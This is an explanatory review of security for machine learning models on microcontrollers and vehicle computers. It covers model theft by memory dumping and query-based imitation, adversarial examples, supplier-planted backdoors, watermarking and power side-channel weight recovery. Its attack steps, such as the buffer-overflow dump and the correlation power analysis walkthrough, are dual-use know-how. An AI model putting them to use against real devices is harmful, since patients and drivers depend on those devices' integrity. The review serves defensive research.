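# Protecting on-device machine learning models in safety-critical embedded systems

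## Machine learning models inside embedded devices

An embedded device is a product with a built-in computer that does one job, such as an insulin pump or a car's battery controller. Often that computer is a microcontroller, a small chip with a processor, working memory, and flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Most microcontrollers lack virtual memory, which laptops and phones use to keep one program from reading another's data. Machine learning on microcontrollers, called tinyML, is already common. In *TensorFlow Lite Micro*, David, Duke and colleagues (2020) put the number of microcontrollers worldwide at more than 250 billion and reported that billions of devices were using small neural networks to listen for a wake word. According to *From Compression to Deployment* (2026), the cheapest microcontrollers cost a few dollars and ship in tens of billions a year, many of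 them for wearables and vehicle subsystems.

Running a model on the device saves the energy of constant radio transmission, gives answers sooner and keeps private recordings off the network. Nagarajan and Polachan (2026), in *ArrythML*, give all three as reasons for putting a heart-rhythm model on the wearable itself. The drawback is that a company that ships a model inside a product also hands out its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. If the company ran the model on its own servers, it could keep the weights and send out only the answers.

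### From training to the chip

Training needs far more memory and computing power than a microcontroller has, so engineers do it on ordinary computers or in a data centre. The device normally performs only inference, which means running the finished model on an input to get an answer. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, describes the same sequence for phones and other small devices. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (Saha, Sandha and Srivastava, 2022) adds an occasional last step, in which the device adjusts the model to its own data.

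Nagarajan and Polachan trained models to detect abnormal heartbeats and ran them on a chip for a patch. Their better model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. The input is one heartbeat, resampled to 300 points, and the narrowest layers have 32 neurons. They trained it only on normal beats from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a set of 48 half-hour recordings from the 1970s. As a result, it rebuilds normal beats well and most abnormal ones badly. The patch flags a beat as abnormal when the rebuilding error exceeds a threshold.

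The layer sizes imply about 177,000 learned parameters. At four bytes each, they take up about 691 KB, the size Nagarajan and Polachan report for the trained network. According to Saha and colleagues, a typical microcontroller has 1 MB of flash for all code and data, including the model, and 128 KB of working memory.

Quantisation makes the network smaller. It stores weights and intermediate values as small integers, usually 8 bits wide, in place of 32-bit floating-point numbers. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) set out the rule that Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* also uses:

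real value = scale × (integer − zero point)

Suppose a heart signal runs from −2.0 to +3.1 millivolts. A signed 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so 255 steps of 0.02 mV cover the range. A zero point of −28 means that the integer −28 represents exactly 0 mV. A reading of 1.5 mV becomes 47, because 0.02 × (47 − (−28)) = 0.02 × 75 = 1.5. A reading of 1.507 mV also becomes 47, so the 0.007 mV difference is lost. Any reading above 3.1 mV becomes 127. For weights, Google fixes the zero point at 0, because any other value would add a sum that the chip has to recompute at every inference.

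Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, estimate that quantisation reduces memory use by a factor of four and energy per multiplication by a factor of about twenty. Nagarajan and Polachan's heartbeat network shrank from 691 to 180 KB. The full-precision network caught 94% of abnormal beats and the quantised one 85%, but they tested the first on about 1,900 beats and the second on more than 95,000, and changed the training data in between, so the nine-point difference can't be attributed to quantisation alone. The quantised network scored almost the same on the chip as on a PC.

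A converter then writes the network into a file. The usual tool is TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT (*EdgeMark*, 2025), and its files use a compact format called FlatBuffers. Most microcontrollers have no file system, so developers turn the file into a C array, a list of byte values in source code, and compile it into the firmware, the device's built-in software. A programming tool then writes the firmware to flash.

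When the device starts, the application points an interpreter to that array. The interpreter, a program of less than 2 KB, goes through the layers in order and calls the right arithmetic routine for each. The application also sets aside a fixed block of working memory, the arena, for intermediate values. David and colleagues explain that the interpreter allocates memory only during start-up, so that a device meant to run for months does not run out of memory partway through. For each new heartbeat, preprocessing code filters the signal, cuts out one beat and stretches it to 300 points. The network then computes its reconstruction in the arena, and a few lines of application code compare the error with the threshold.

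### What lies where

| Part | Location | Content in a heart-rhythm device |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Flash, inside the model array | About 177,000 numbers, nearly all 8-bit |
| Description of the layers | Flash, inside the same array | Type, size and order of each layer |
| Inference library | Flash, as program code | Interpreter and arithmetic routines |
| Preprocessing code | Flash, as program code | Filtering, beat detection, resampling |
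| Decision threshold | Flash, in the application | One number, about 0.052 |
| Intermediate values | Working memory, in the arena | The input beat, each layer's output, the rebuilt beat |

The weights and the layer list sit together in one contiguous block, separate from the code. David and colleagues chose this design so that a manufacturer can update a model by replacing only that block. The alternative, generating program code from the model, scatters weights and layer sizes throughout the binary. Keeping them in one block also makes the model easier to copy or replace for anyone else who can read or write the flash.

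The model array is also only part of what produces an answer. The firmware in Nagarajan and Polachan's test took about 744 KB of flash and 218 KB of working memory, and its two alternative networks accounted for only about 222 KB of the flash. The alarm threshold is outside both networks. Raising it far enough would prevent an intact model from ever triggering an alarm, and a check that covers only the model array would miss the change.

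### Hardware classes

*TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares devices from a standard set of benchmarks. One tinyML board, the NUCLEO-L4R5ZI, has 640 KB of working memory and 2 MB of storage and runs at 120 MHz. A Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, has 8 GB of memory and runs at 2.4 GHz, and a Samsung Galaxy S24 phone has 8 GB and runs at 3.2 GHz. These two devices have more than 12,000 times the board's memory and 20 to 27 times its clock speed, so a security measure that runs easily on a phone may not fit on the board.

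Microcontrollers vary in capability. Abushahla and colleagues list the STM32N6, which has 4.2 MB of working memory, an 800 MHz clock and a built-in neural network accelerator. Models also vary in size. In *ECG-LDC*, Tran, Tran and Do (2026) fit a heart-rhythm classifier into 3.86 KB, though on a chip with reconfigurable logic rather than a microcontroller.

Automated vehicles run their main perception models, which detect pedestrians and other cars, on large processors rather than microcontrollers. According to NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits*, a current vehicle computer for developers has 64 GB of working memory, 256 GB of storage and a peak rate of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and draws 350 watts. Some recent driving models need a large part of that memory. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Roh, Kim and Kim, 2026) puts the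 requirement at 20 to 60 GB for networks that go all the way from camera image to planned path. Its example, Alpamayo-R1-10B, has about 11 billion learned numbers, some 60,000 times as many as the heartbeat network.

Vehicles use TinyML for small sensor and control tasks. In *Characterization of Neural Networks Automatically Mapped on Automotive-grade Microcontrollers*, Crocioni, Gruosso and colleagues (2021) ran two such tasks, detecting intruders on the network that links a car's control units and estimating the remaining capacity of a lithium-ion battery. Newer chips support more tasks of the same kind. The Stellar P3E, which the electronics news site CNX Software described in February 2026, is a microcontroller for electric powertrains with a built-in neural accelerator. In *Stellar P3E, 1st automotive MCU with an Neural-ART*, the manufacturer, STMicroelectronics, names anomaly detection,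 adaptive control and virtual sensors, which estimate a quantity from other readings instead of measuring it. The company expects full production by the end of 2026. A security result from a microcontroller may well apply to these parts of a car, but applying it to the perception computer requires new evidence.

### A heart-rhythm patch and a vehicle computer

Two hypothetical devices, one from each end of this range, serve as examples. The first is a heart-rhythm patch that a patient wears at home for two weeks. It has a small battery and a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of working memory. Its model labels each heartbeat normal or abnormal, and after a run of abnormal beats the patch alerts the patient and the clinic. If the model misses a dangerous rhythm, treatment comes late or not at all. If it labels healthy beats abnormal, the patient makes a needless trip to hospital,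 and after several false alarms may ignore a real one. The patch can also stop working, and unless it reports the failure, the patient gets no alert, just as with a healthy heart.

Even without an attacker, Nagarajan and Polachan's model made many mistakes. On the chip, it caught 85% of abnormal beats, but only 55% of the beats it flagged were abnormal by the database's labels. Their abstract gives a better figure, an F1-score (a combined measure of both) of 79%, but this excludes recordings and beats they judged noisy or ambiguous. The beats were also read from a memory card, not from a person wearing the patch. If someone tampered with a model like this, the resulting errors would be hard to distinguish from its ordinary ones.

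The second device is the perception computer of an automated vehicle. Its model takes in camera, radar and laser-scanner data many times a second and outputs the position and speed of everything nearby, which the driving software uses to brake and steer. Missing a pedestrian can cause a collision within seconds, and detecting an obstacle that isn't there can cause hard braking in front of a lorry. At 30 metres a second the car covers three metres in a tenth of a second, so a correct answer that arrives late may be no better than a wrong one. The patch has more time to spare, since Nagarajan and Polachan measured 9 milliseconds per inference and a resting heart beats about once a second.

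### Four security properties

Confidentiality means that nobody learns the model's weights or structure without permission. Integrity means that the model, the code around it and the computation are free of unauthorised changes, so it covers the patch's threshold as well as the weights. Authenticity means that the model comes from the manufacturer and is the version the manufacturer intended for this device. An intact file can lack authenticity, for instance when someone loads the manufacturer's model for another product. Availability means that the model produces its output by the time the device needs it.

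Huckelberry and colleagues include which of these properties each attack harms in a severity score, though the score has no separate entry for authenticity. Reading a device's memory harms only confidentiality, while writing to it harms integrity and availability. An attack on the update mechanism can harm all three.

Patients and passengers depend on the model's integrity, authenticity and availability. Confidentiality mainly protects the manufacturer's investment, but it also affects safety, because an attacker with a copy of the model can use it to prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the unmodified model on the device give wrong outputs. Research on defences focuses more on the manufacturer's interests. In the literature Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, half the defences address theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.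 Roughly a third of the attack papers cover adversarial attacks, but the review found no papers on defending against them.

### Four attackers

In their survey, Huckelberry and colleagues assume an attacker who has physical or remote access, can send any message on the device's network, and can carry out complex physical attacks. This is a sensible worst case, but few real attackers have all of these capabilities, and a defence that stops one attacker may not stop another. It therefore helps to sort attackers by what they can access.

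A remote attacker can reach only what the device exposes to a network: the patch's Bluetooth link and the phone app it connects to, the car's mobile connection, and the server that sends out updates. But a single flaw may give the attacker access to every device of the same type at once.

Someone who owns or steals a device can examine it for as long as they like. They can open the case, connect an inexpensive debugging tool, and feed the model chosen inputs and record its outputs. The owner may not wish anyone harm, and could be a competitor who bought a patch at a pharmacy to copy its model. If every patch carries the same model, extracting it from one patch exposes the model used in all of them.

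A laboratory with specialist equipment starts from the same position but can also measure side channels, which are physical traces of computation, such as power use or electromagnetic emission, that reveal secrets. It can also attempt fault injection, which means deliberately disturbing the chip to make it compute wrongly. Such work is slow and damages some of the devices. It is worthwhile when the result applies beyond the device tested, for example when a whole product line shares one secret key.

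Before delivery, a supplier has access to the training data, the finished network, the conversion tools, the firmware or the chip, depending on the contract. It can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and the manufacturer may then sign and install the altered model. Checks on the patient's patch or in the customer's car would not detect the change, because the file is the one the manufacturer approved.

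## Copying a model from memory or by imitation

Someone who wants the patch's heart-rhythm model can read it out of the chip or train an imitation of it. Reading it out produces an exact copy, which has the same structure and weights and so gives the same answer to every input. An imitation is a functional copy, which gives nearly the same answers even if its weights differ.

The usual measure of a functional copy is its fidelity:

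fidelity = inputs on which copy and original agree ÷ inputs tested

Fidelity is how closely a copy's answers match the original's, while accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. A copy with perfect fidelity therefore repeats all the original's mistakes. A thief may also recover only the model's structure, the list of layers without the weights, which can't classify heartbeats on its own.

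An exact copy saves a competitor the whole cost of collecting data and training, and the original's engineers have already made the model small enough to run on a cheap chip. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a review of model theft from devices, that a thief also has to work out what the model expects as input and what its outputs mean. For the patch, that includes the preprocessing and the alarm threshold. A functional copy requires some training, but its weights differ from the original's, which makes the theft harder to prove. Copying only the structure saves just some design work.

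An attacker who wants to fool the device can test inputs on an exact copy of its model. If the copy runs with the same arithmetic as the device, an input that fools the copy will also fool the device. With a functional copy, the attacker can only make an informed guess about which inputs will work. Knowing the model's structure can make it easier to imitate. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an attack that recovered a model's layout and image size from memory-timing measurements, which made the later extraction up to 5.8 times more effective.

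### Theft from memory

In *Model theft attack against a tinyML application*, Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez (2024) exploited a software flaw to make an exact copy of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network ran on X-HEEP, an open-source microcontroller built on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The researchers loaded the microcontroller's design onto a reconfigurable chip and gave it 512 KB of working memory.

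RISC-V makes memory protection and privilege levels optional, and X-HEEP's processor cores had neither. Memory protection lets a chip block reading, writing or execution in chosen regions of memory. Privilege levels let ordinary code run with fewer rights than critical code. Without these features, any code running on X-HEEP could access all of the memory.

Porsia and colleagues deliberately added a buffer overflow to the digit-recognition program, which received images through a serial port. The program copied as many bytes as the sender announced, even if they didn't fit in the space reserved for the image. The excess bytes overwrote neighbouring memory, including the address of the instruction the processor should return to. An over-long "image" could therefore make the chip run instructions hidden inside it, and those instructions sent the whole data memory out through the serial port.

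The model was easy to find in this data because every TensorFlow Lite file has a standard marker near its beginning. The file also lists the positions of its internal parts, so the thieves could copy everything from the marker onwards without knowing where the file ended, and the standard interpreter would load it.

Porsia and colleagues propose a fix that needs both missing features. The inference library would run in privileged mode and the command-handling code in a restricted user mode, and the memory protection unit would let only privileged code read the model. The manufacturer could also prevent the chip from executing anything stored as data, and deny user-mode code direct access to the serial port. Memory protection alone would not be enough, because all code on X-HEEP runs in RISC-V's most privileged mode, which ignores the restrictions by default.

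Porsia and colleagues could not try the fix on X-HEEP, so they have not measured how much time or energy it would take. The fix would also leave the inference library with full rights, and a flaw in the library could expose the model again.

The researchers wrote the flaw themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often real products contain one. They also assumed an attacker with unrestricted physical access and a full map of the memory, and their digit model had no commercial value. The result does show that on a chip that gives all code full rights, one mistake in a command parser can expose the entire model. The patch takes commands over Bluetooth, so a similar mistake there might let a remote attacker copy the model. An owner with a debugging tool may not need a software flaw, unless read-out protection blocks the tool.

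Attackers can often steal a model from a phone app without copying it from memory or imitating it. Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps published since 2020 and found 16,500 models in them, of which about 3,000 were distinct. They could extract 34% of the distinct models in plain form by unpacking the app. Counting every instance, the share was 49%, so the unprotected models tended to be reused in more apps.

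More demanding methods did badly on the same collection. A tool that searches a running app's memory for decrypted models could handle the file formats of only 27 distinct encrypted models. Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten and recovered no complete model. Some apps blocked the tool, and others required a local bank account or phone number before they would start the model. A query-based tool could not load any of the eight models in its format. Most of these failures came from fragile research software and apps that were hard to work with, so they are weak evidence that the defences work. The Android figures also can't be generalised to microcontrollers, whose firmware is usually not available in app stores.

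### Imitation through queries

An attacker who can't read the memory can still imitate the model by feeding it inputs of the kind the device normally receives and recording its answers. The attacker then trains a new network, the substitute, on these inputs, using the recorded answers in place of labels from human experts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, use the term "query budget" for the number of queries an attacker can make. To get more from this budget, the attacker can use earlier answers to choose later queries, concentrating on inputs where a small change would alter the answer.

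Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, used this method on two 8-bit models from a standard tinyML benchmark. One sorts small colour photos into ten classes, and the other detects whether a picture contains a person. In their set-up, a second microcontroller replaces the camera, sends in stored images and reads the result from an output pin. The attacker sees only the predicted class, without confidence scores.

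With 50,000 queries per model, the substitutes agreed with the photo classifier on 83 to 84% of images and with the person detector on 79 to 82%. Huckelberry and colleagues timed 1,000 queries on each of three commercial boards and calculated that all 50,000 would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours. The camera's rate of 30 frames a second, not the chip's speed, limited the fastest board.

The attackers did not need to know the model's structure. The photo classifier is a ResNet, a common type of image network, but a substitute built as a MobileNet, a different type, imitated it slightly better than a larger ResNet did.

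The person detector shows that a substitute's fidelity to the original can differ from its accuracy. The original was right on 85.6% of pictures and the best substitute on only 72%, but the two agreed on 82%. In a task with two possible answers, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If all three figures refer to the same pictures, both models were wrong on about 12% of them, so the substitute repeated roughly 85% of the original's mistakes, which covered 14.4% of the pictures.

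These results depend on queries that Huckelberry and colleagues drew from the same collection of images that had trained the original model. A real attacker would seldom have the manufacturer's data, but for some products a public substitute exists. For example, the heartbeat recordings that Nagarajan and Polachan used are free to download.

Other imitations were less accurate. In the Bosch study *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) copied a digit classifier that was 99.3% accurate and got a substitute that was 90% accurate. Their copy of a model that distinguishes three hand gestures reached 69%, against 92% for the original. A competitor could hardly sell a heart monitor that was this much worse than the original, but a rough copy may be good enough for someone who only wants to find the original's weak points.

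### When the attacker owns the device

A company that runs its model on a server can charge for each query, watch for suspicious patterns and close an account, but these limits don't apply to someone who owns a patch. The owner can query the model by playing recorded heartbeats into the electrodes. At a natural rate of about one beat a second, 50,000 queries take about 14 hours. If the owner can bypass the electrodes and feed beats straight to the model, at 9 milliseconds each, they take seven and a half minutes. The patch does make imitation harder in one way. It raises an alert only after a run of abnormal beats, so the owner gets less than one answer per beat.

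Nayan and colleagues doubt that query attacks are practical on small devices. They argue that even 10,000 queries would noticeably raise power consumption, and that a defender could detect this and cut the attacker off. This is a good objection when the attacker is secretly using someone else's device. But an attacker who owns the device can replace the battery, and has no defender to stop them unless the device itself limits the number of inferences.

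Some defences change the model's answers instead. Adaptive misinformation, a method that Nayan and colleagues describe, returns false predictions for inputs that look unlike the training data. It cut the accuracy of an attacker's copy to 14.3%. This would be dangerous in the patch, because a rare arrhythmia may also look unlike the training data, and the patient needs a correct answer.

### From a copy to an injury

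Theft by itself injures nobody. The argument that copying endangers patients and passengers has three premises:

1. With a copy, an attacker can design adversarial examples offline.
2. Inputs that fool the copy also fool the device.
3. The attacker can get such an input to a victim's device.

**Designing the input.** The simplest standard method, the fast gradient sign method, computes

altered input = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

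Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, and J a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the error. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, repeats this in smaller steps.

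An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate gradients, which is why a copy is useful. The calculation doesn't work directly on an 8-bit model, even an exact copy, because rounding makes the output change in steps. The gradient is zero within each step and undefined at each jump. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, explain that an attacker has to convert the model back to floating-point numbers first. A substitute trained from queries already uses floating-point numbers.

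An attacker can also find adversarial examples without a copy of the model, by querying the device repeatedly. One such method cut the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's 8-bit photo classifier from 87.5% to 6.5%. These methods need thousands of queries for each altered image, according to Huckelberry and colleagues, and they had no effect on a person detector in Costa and Pinto's tests. Keeping a model secret therefore slows attacks and sometimes defeats a particular method, but it doesn't make the device safe from adversarial examples.

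Shah and colleagues altered inputs on a PC to fool the models, then tested them on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi, the digit classifier misread 2.5% of images at an alteration strength of 0.01, 24.5% at 0.1, and 67.9% at 0.31. Stronger alterations had no further effect. On the ESP32, a microcontroller, the gesture model's error rate rose from 12% at strength 0.01 to 96% at 0.9.

These figures are weaker evidence about stolen models than they seem, because Shah and colleagues report computing the alterations from the original model, not from the copy they had just trained. They showed that a model keeps its weaknesses when it moves from a PC to a small device. The strongest alterations were also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, 0.31 is almost a third of the range.

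Costa and Pinto used a full-precision network to create altered inputs, then tested them on an 8-bit version of the same network. Accuracy depended heavily on the attack method. The 8-bit photo classifier was 78.4% accurate against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, but 5.6% accurate against one form of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Costa and Pinto give two reasons why transfer can fail. First, rounding can erase a small alteration, just as the 8-bit heart signal loses the difference between 1.5 and 1.507 mV. Rounding can also enlarge an alteration that just reaches the next step. Second, quantisation can change which direction of alteration is harmful. For the photo classifier and the person detector, the gradients of the full-precision and 8-bit versions were on average at right angles.

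Costa and Pinto conclude from these results that adversarial examples generally transfer poorly to 8-bit models. Huckelberry and colleagues dispute this. Their experiment comes closest to the theft scenario because they developed the alterations on substitute models trained from queries. When they let each pixel change by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, the accuracy of the 8-bit photo classifier fell from 85.3% to 38.0%.

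| Experiment | Task | Alterations made on | Method | Accuracy of the 8-bit model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Pinto | Photos, ten classes | Full-precision version of the same network | DeepFool | 87.5% → 78.4% |
| Costa and Pinto | Photos, ten classes | Full-precision version of the same network | Carlini–Wagner | 87.5% → 5.6% |
| Costa and Pinto | Person or no person | Full-precision version of the same network | DeepFool | 91.0% → 69.9% |
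| Costa and Pinto | Person or no person | Full-precision version of the same network | Carlini–Wagner | 91.0% → 3.3% |
| Huckelberry and colleagues | Photos, ten classes | Substitute trained from queries | Projected gradient descent | 85.3% → 38.0% |
| Huckelberry and colleagues | Person or no person | Substitute trained from queries | Fast gradient sign | 86.1% → 73.4% |

The two papers' findings conflict less than they appear to. An attacker can choose the method, so the worst result matters more to a defender than the average, and Costa and Pinto's worst results are severe. Huckelberry and colleagues' attack lowered the accuracy of the full-precision photo classifier by 44.6 points, almost as much as the 47.3 points for the quantised version, although they call the attack specific to quantised hardware. Quantisation does weaken several competing attacks.

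The person-detection results give a reason to worry more about exact copies than about imitations. Images altered using a detector's own full-precision version reduced its accuracy to almost nothing, while images altered using a substitute lowered accuracy by at most 13 points. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different networks and methods. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a task with only two possible answers gives an altered image fewer wrong classes to fall into and the substitute less to learn from. The patch's task also has two possible answers, but none of these experiments used heart signals, so it is unknown how well an attack developed on a copied heart-rhythm model would transfer.

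In the laboratory, the researchers fed altered images to the model as digital data. An attacker can do the same with a device in their possession, but to injure someone else, they must change what that person's device senses. Alterations tailored to one stored photo are of little use against a camera whose view keeps changing.

A printed pattern that works in many scenes would be more useful to an attacker. Huckelberry and colleagues mention two possibilities, a sticker that hides a car from a parking camera and clothing that defeats a person detector, but tested neither. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) provides some support for the idea with tests of small, conspicuous patches placed in an image. Patches designed on a 32-bit model remained highly effective on 8-bit versions of it, probably because rounding can't erase a change that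 large. These patches were also designed on the original model, not on a stolen imitation.

An attacker would have to alter the electrical signal between the patient's skin and the chip to attack the heart-rhythm patch, and anyone with that much access could take the patch off. The vehicle's cameras record public roads, where anyone can put up a sticker. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which researchers reconstructed object-detection and route-planning models through queries, and they warn that such copies make it easier to design misleading traffic signs. The vehicle also has radar and a laser scanner, which a printed pattern is unlikely to affect in the same way.

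The argument is therefore weak for the patch and stronger for the car, though nobody in these studies showed a copied model leading to a failure on the road. If such an attack did succeed, every car with the same model could misread the same sticker, and Huckelberry and colleagues note that many embedded devices are difficult or impossible to update.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A manufacturer that can't prevent copying can hide a signature, called a watermark, in its model to help prove that a copy was made. *Robust Watermarking of Tiny Neural Networks by Fine-Tuning and Post-Training Approaches* (2025), from STMicroelectronics and the University of Pavia, compares two main kinds. The owner can either hide a string of bits in the weights or internal values and later extract it to prove ownership, or train the model to respond unusually to a few secret trigger inputs.

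To check for hidden bits, the owner needs access to the suspect model's internals, and so may have to break into a competitor's chip. Checking for a trigger response requires only queries to the model. But a secret response to a chosen trigger is technically a backdoor, even if the manufacturer put it there, and in a medical device someone has to show that this additional behaviour is harmless.

Small models also have less room for a signature. A large network has many weights to spare, while in a tiny one a long watermark can reduce accuracy, and removing the watermark may be easier. Adorante, Facchinetti and Pau (2025), in *Optimized FreeMark Post-Training White-Box Watermarking of Tiny Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone. For a photo classifier of 96 KiB, the owner runs 200 chosen images through the model and condenses the values inside one layer into 20 numbers,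 s. The owner also picks a random message of 128 bits, a random list of 20 numbers, μ, and a table of numbers, A, that turns μ into an error-protected form of the message. The secret key consists of A and

d = α × s − μ

where α is a scaling factor. To test a suspect model, the owner runs the same 200 images, obtains new numbers s′, and applies A to α × s′ − d. If the suspect is an exact copy, s′ equals s, the result is μ, and the message reappears. If someone has changed the model slightly, most of the bits still come out right, and the test allows up to 20% of them to be wrong.

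A thief can try to destroy a watermark by retraining the model a little, setting small weights to zero, rounding the weights more coarsely or adding noise to them. Adorante and colleagues tried all four on the photo classifier and on a 320 KiB person detector. Whenever the photo classifier remained accurate, the watermark survived, and they report similar results for the person detector. They did not test a substitute model trained on the original's answers to queries. Such a model has its own weights and perhaps a different structure, so there is little reason to expect the 20 numbers to match.

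Even a perfect match may not settle who owns a model. *MeMark* (2026), on watermarks for spiking networks, which compute with brief pulses, points out that a claimant with access to a model's internals can choose a key that already fits it. The method of Adorante and colleagues looks especially vulnerable to this, because the owner fits the key to a finished model and a thief could do the same. *MeMark* has the owner commit to the key and the protected model before publication. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) adds another safeguard by computing the watermark's bits from the secret key with a hash function, a one-way scrambling procedure, so a thief can't pick the bits first and then invent a key to match.

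Most watermarking methods adjust a model by training it, but model files on phones are read-only and support only inference, so an app store, for example, can't use them to watermark a model already on sale. The tool *THEMIS* solves this by rebuilding a writable version of the model and calculating the necessary changes without training.

A fingerprint requires no change to the model, which is an advantage for a manufacturer that has already tested a medical device. The owner looks for inputs on which the model already behaves distinctively, such as training examples it gets wrong, and checks whether a suspect model behaves the same way. According to *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), the difficulty is finding inputs that still identify a copy after someone has modified it, but never match a similar model that another company trained independently. False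 accusations are a particular risk with heart-rhythm models if several companies train on the same public recordings and their models make the same mistakes.

Watermarks and fingerprints can help a manufacturer win a lawsuit or identify a counterfeit patch that runs the manufacturer's model with the wrong threshold, but they can't protect the person wearing the patch at the time. The device doesn't check for either before producing a result, and a watermark doesn't make a model more resistant to altered inputs. An attacker who uses a copy only to design such inputs also has no reason to sell or publish it, so the owner has no suspect model to test.

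## Recovering weights from power use and electromagnetic emissions

Read-out protection may stop a debugging tool from reading the patch's flash, but the processor still has to load every weight and multiply by it at each inference. The current it draws depends slightly on the numbers involved. The laboratory attacker can record this current, or the electromagnetic field around the chip, and try to infer the weights from the recordings, called traces.

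An attacker can work out part of a network's structure from the shapes of operations in a single trace. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021) call this simple power analysis in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*. Recovering the weights takes many traces and statistical analysis. The usual method, correlation analysis, comes from attacks that recover secret keys from encryption chips.

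### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

Correlation analysis relies on a rough physical rule: a chip uses slightly more power to handle a number with more 1s in its binary form. On some chips, the power depends instead on how many bits change between one value and the next. With the first rule, the attack on a single weight has four steps:

1. Run the network on known inputs and record the power while the chip multiplies each input by the secret weight.
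2. Guess a weight, calculate the product for each input and count its 1 bits.
3. Compare the predicted counts with the measurements.
4. Repeat this for every possible weight and keep the guess that fits best.

The measure of fit is the correlation coefficient

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) ÷ √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where hᵢ is the predicted count for input i, tᵢ the measured power, and h̄ and t̄ their averages. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.

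Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the attacker uses the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 7. The power values in this table are invented and use arbitrary units.

| Input | Product with weight 3 | 1 bits | Product with weight 5 | 1 bits | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 = 11 | 2 | 5 = 101 | 2 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 6 = 110 | 2 | 10 = 1010 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 9 = 1001 | 2 | 15 = 1111 | 4 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 21 = 10101 | 3 | 35 = 100011 | 3 | 6.8 |

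A weight of 5 gives predictions of 2, 2, 4, 3, and the measurements follow that pattern closely (r = 0.996). A weight of 3 gives 2, 2, 2, 3, which misses the peak at the third input (r = 0.10). The attacker does not need to know how much power one bit uses, because the correlation depends only on the pattern.

Some weights produce the same pattern. With weight 6, the products are 6, 12, 18 and 42, and the counts of 1s are 2, 2, 2 and 3, just as for weight 3. Doubling a binary number shifts its bits one place left and adds a 0 at the end, so the number of 1s stays the same. In the example, 10, 20, 40 and 80 therefore fit the measurements as well as 5 does.

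An attacker can tell the two weights apart at the next step, when the neuron adds each product to a running sum. If the sum so far is 1, weight 3 gives 4, 7, 10 and 22, which have 1, 3, 2 and 3 one-bits, while weight 6 gives 7, 13, 19 and 43, which have 3, 3, 3 and 4. The attack in *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) targets a similar step, in which the chip adds the neuron's bias, a learned constant, to the products. For an 8-bit weight, the attacker has only 256 candidates to try.

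At first, the attacker knows only the inputs to the first layer. After recovering that layer's weights, they use them to calculate its outputs, which become the known inputs to the second layer. A wrong weight in an early layer can therefore cause errors in later ones.

### Measurements on real chips

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues applied the method to neural networks on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3. They opened the chip's package and measured the electromagnetic field above it. Their largest network had three hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons, with 32-bit floating-point weights.

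The researchers could count the neurons by eye in a trace. They identified the activation function, the non-linear step after each neuron's sum, by how long it took. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with 0, took about 6 microseconds, and the more complicated sigmoid took about 189. To find the boundaries between layers, they tested whether a neuron's power use fitted the inputs of the current layer or the next one.

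With 1,000 traces per experiment, Batina and colleagues recovered weights to about two decimal places. One apparent failure returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89, which is close enough for a working copy. The Cortex-M3 gave noisier signals and required twice as many measurements, which added about 20 seconds. The researchers concluded that the effort would grow linearly with the size of the network, but their largest network had 16 hidden neurons.

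In *Kraken* (March 2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues reported an attack on a much faster chip, the graphics processor in NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. A graphics processor performs many multiplications at once, so the signal from any one is hard to separate. They added up the predicted power of all the simultaneous calculations that used the same weight, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network with 8-bit weights.

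The team reports needing an average of 100,000 traces in one place and 300,000 in another, compared with millions for an earlier attack. An image network applies the same weight at many positions in the picture, so a single trace leaks information about that weight several times. By combining three of these leaks, the team identified one weight after about 10,000 traces. But they had chosen the inputs so that each result they measured depended on only one unknown weight. An attacker who could not choose inputs this way would have to recover four weights together, which would probably take more traces.

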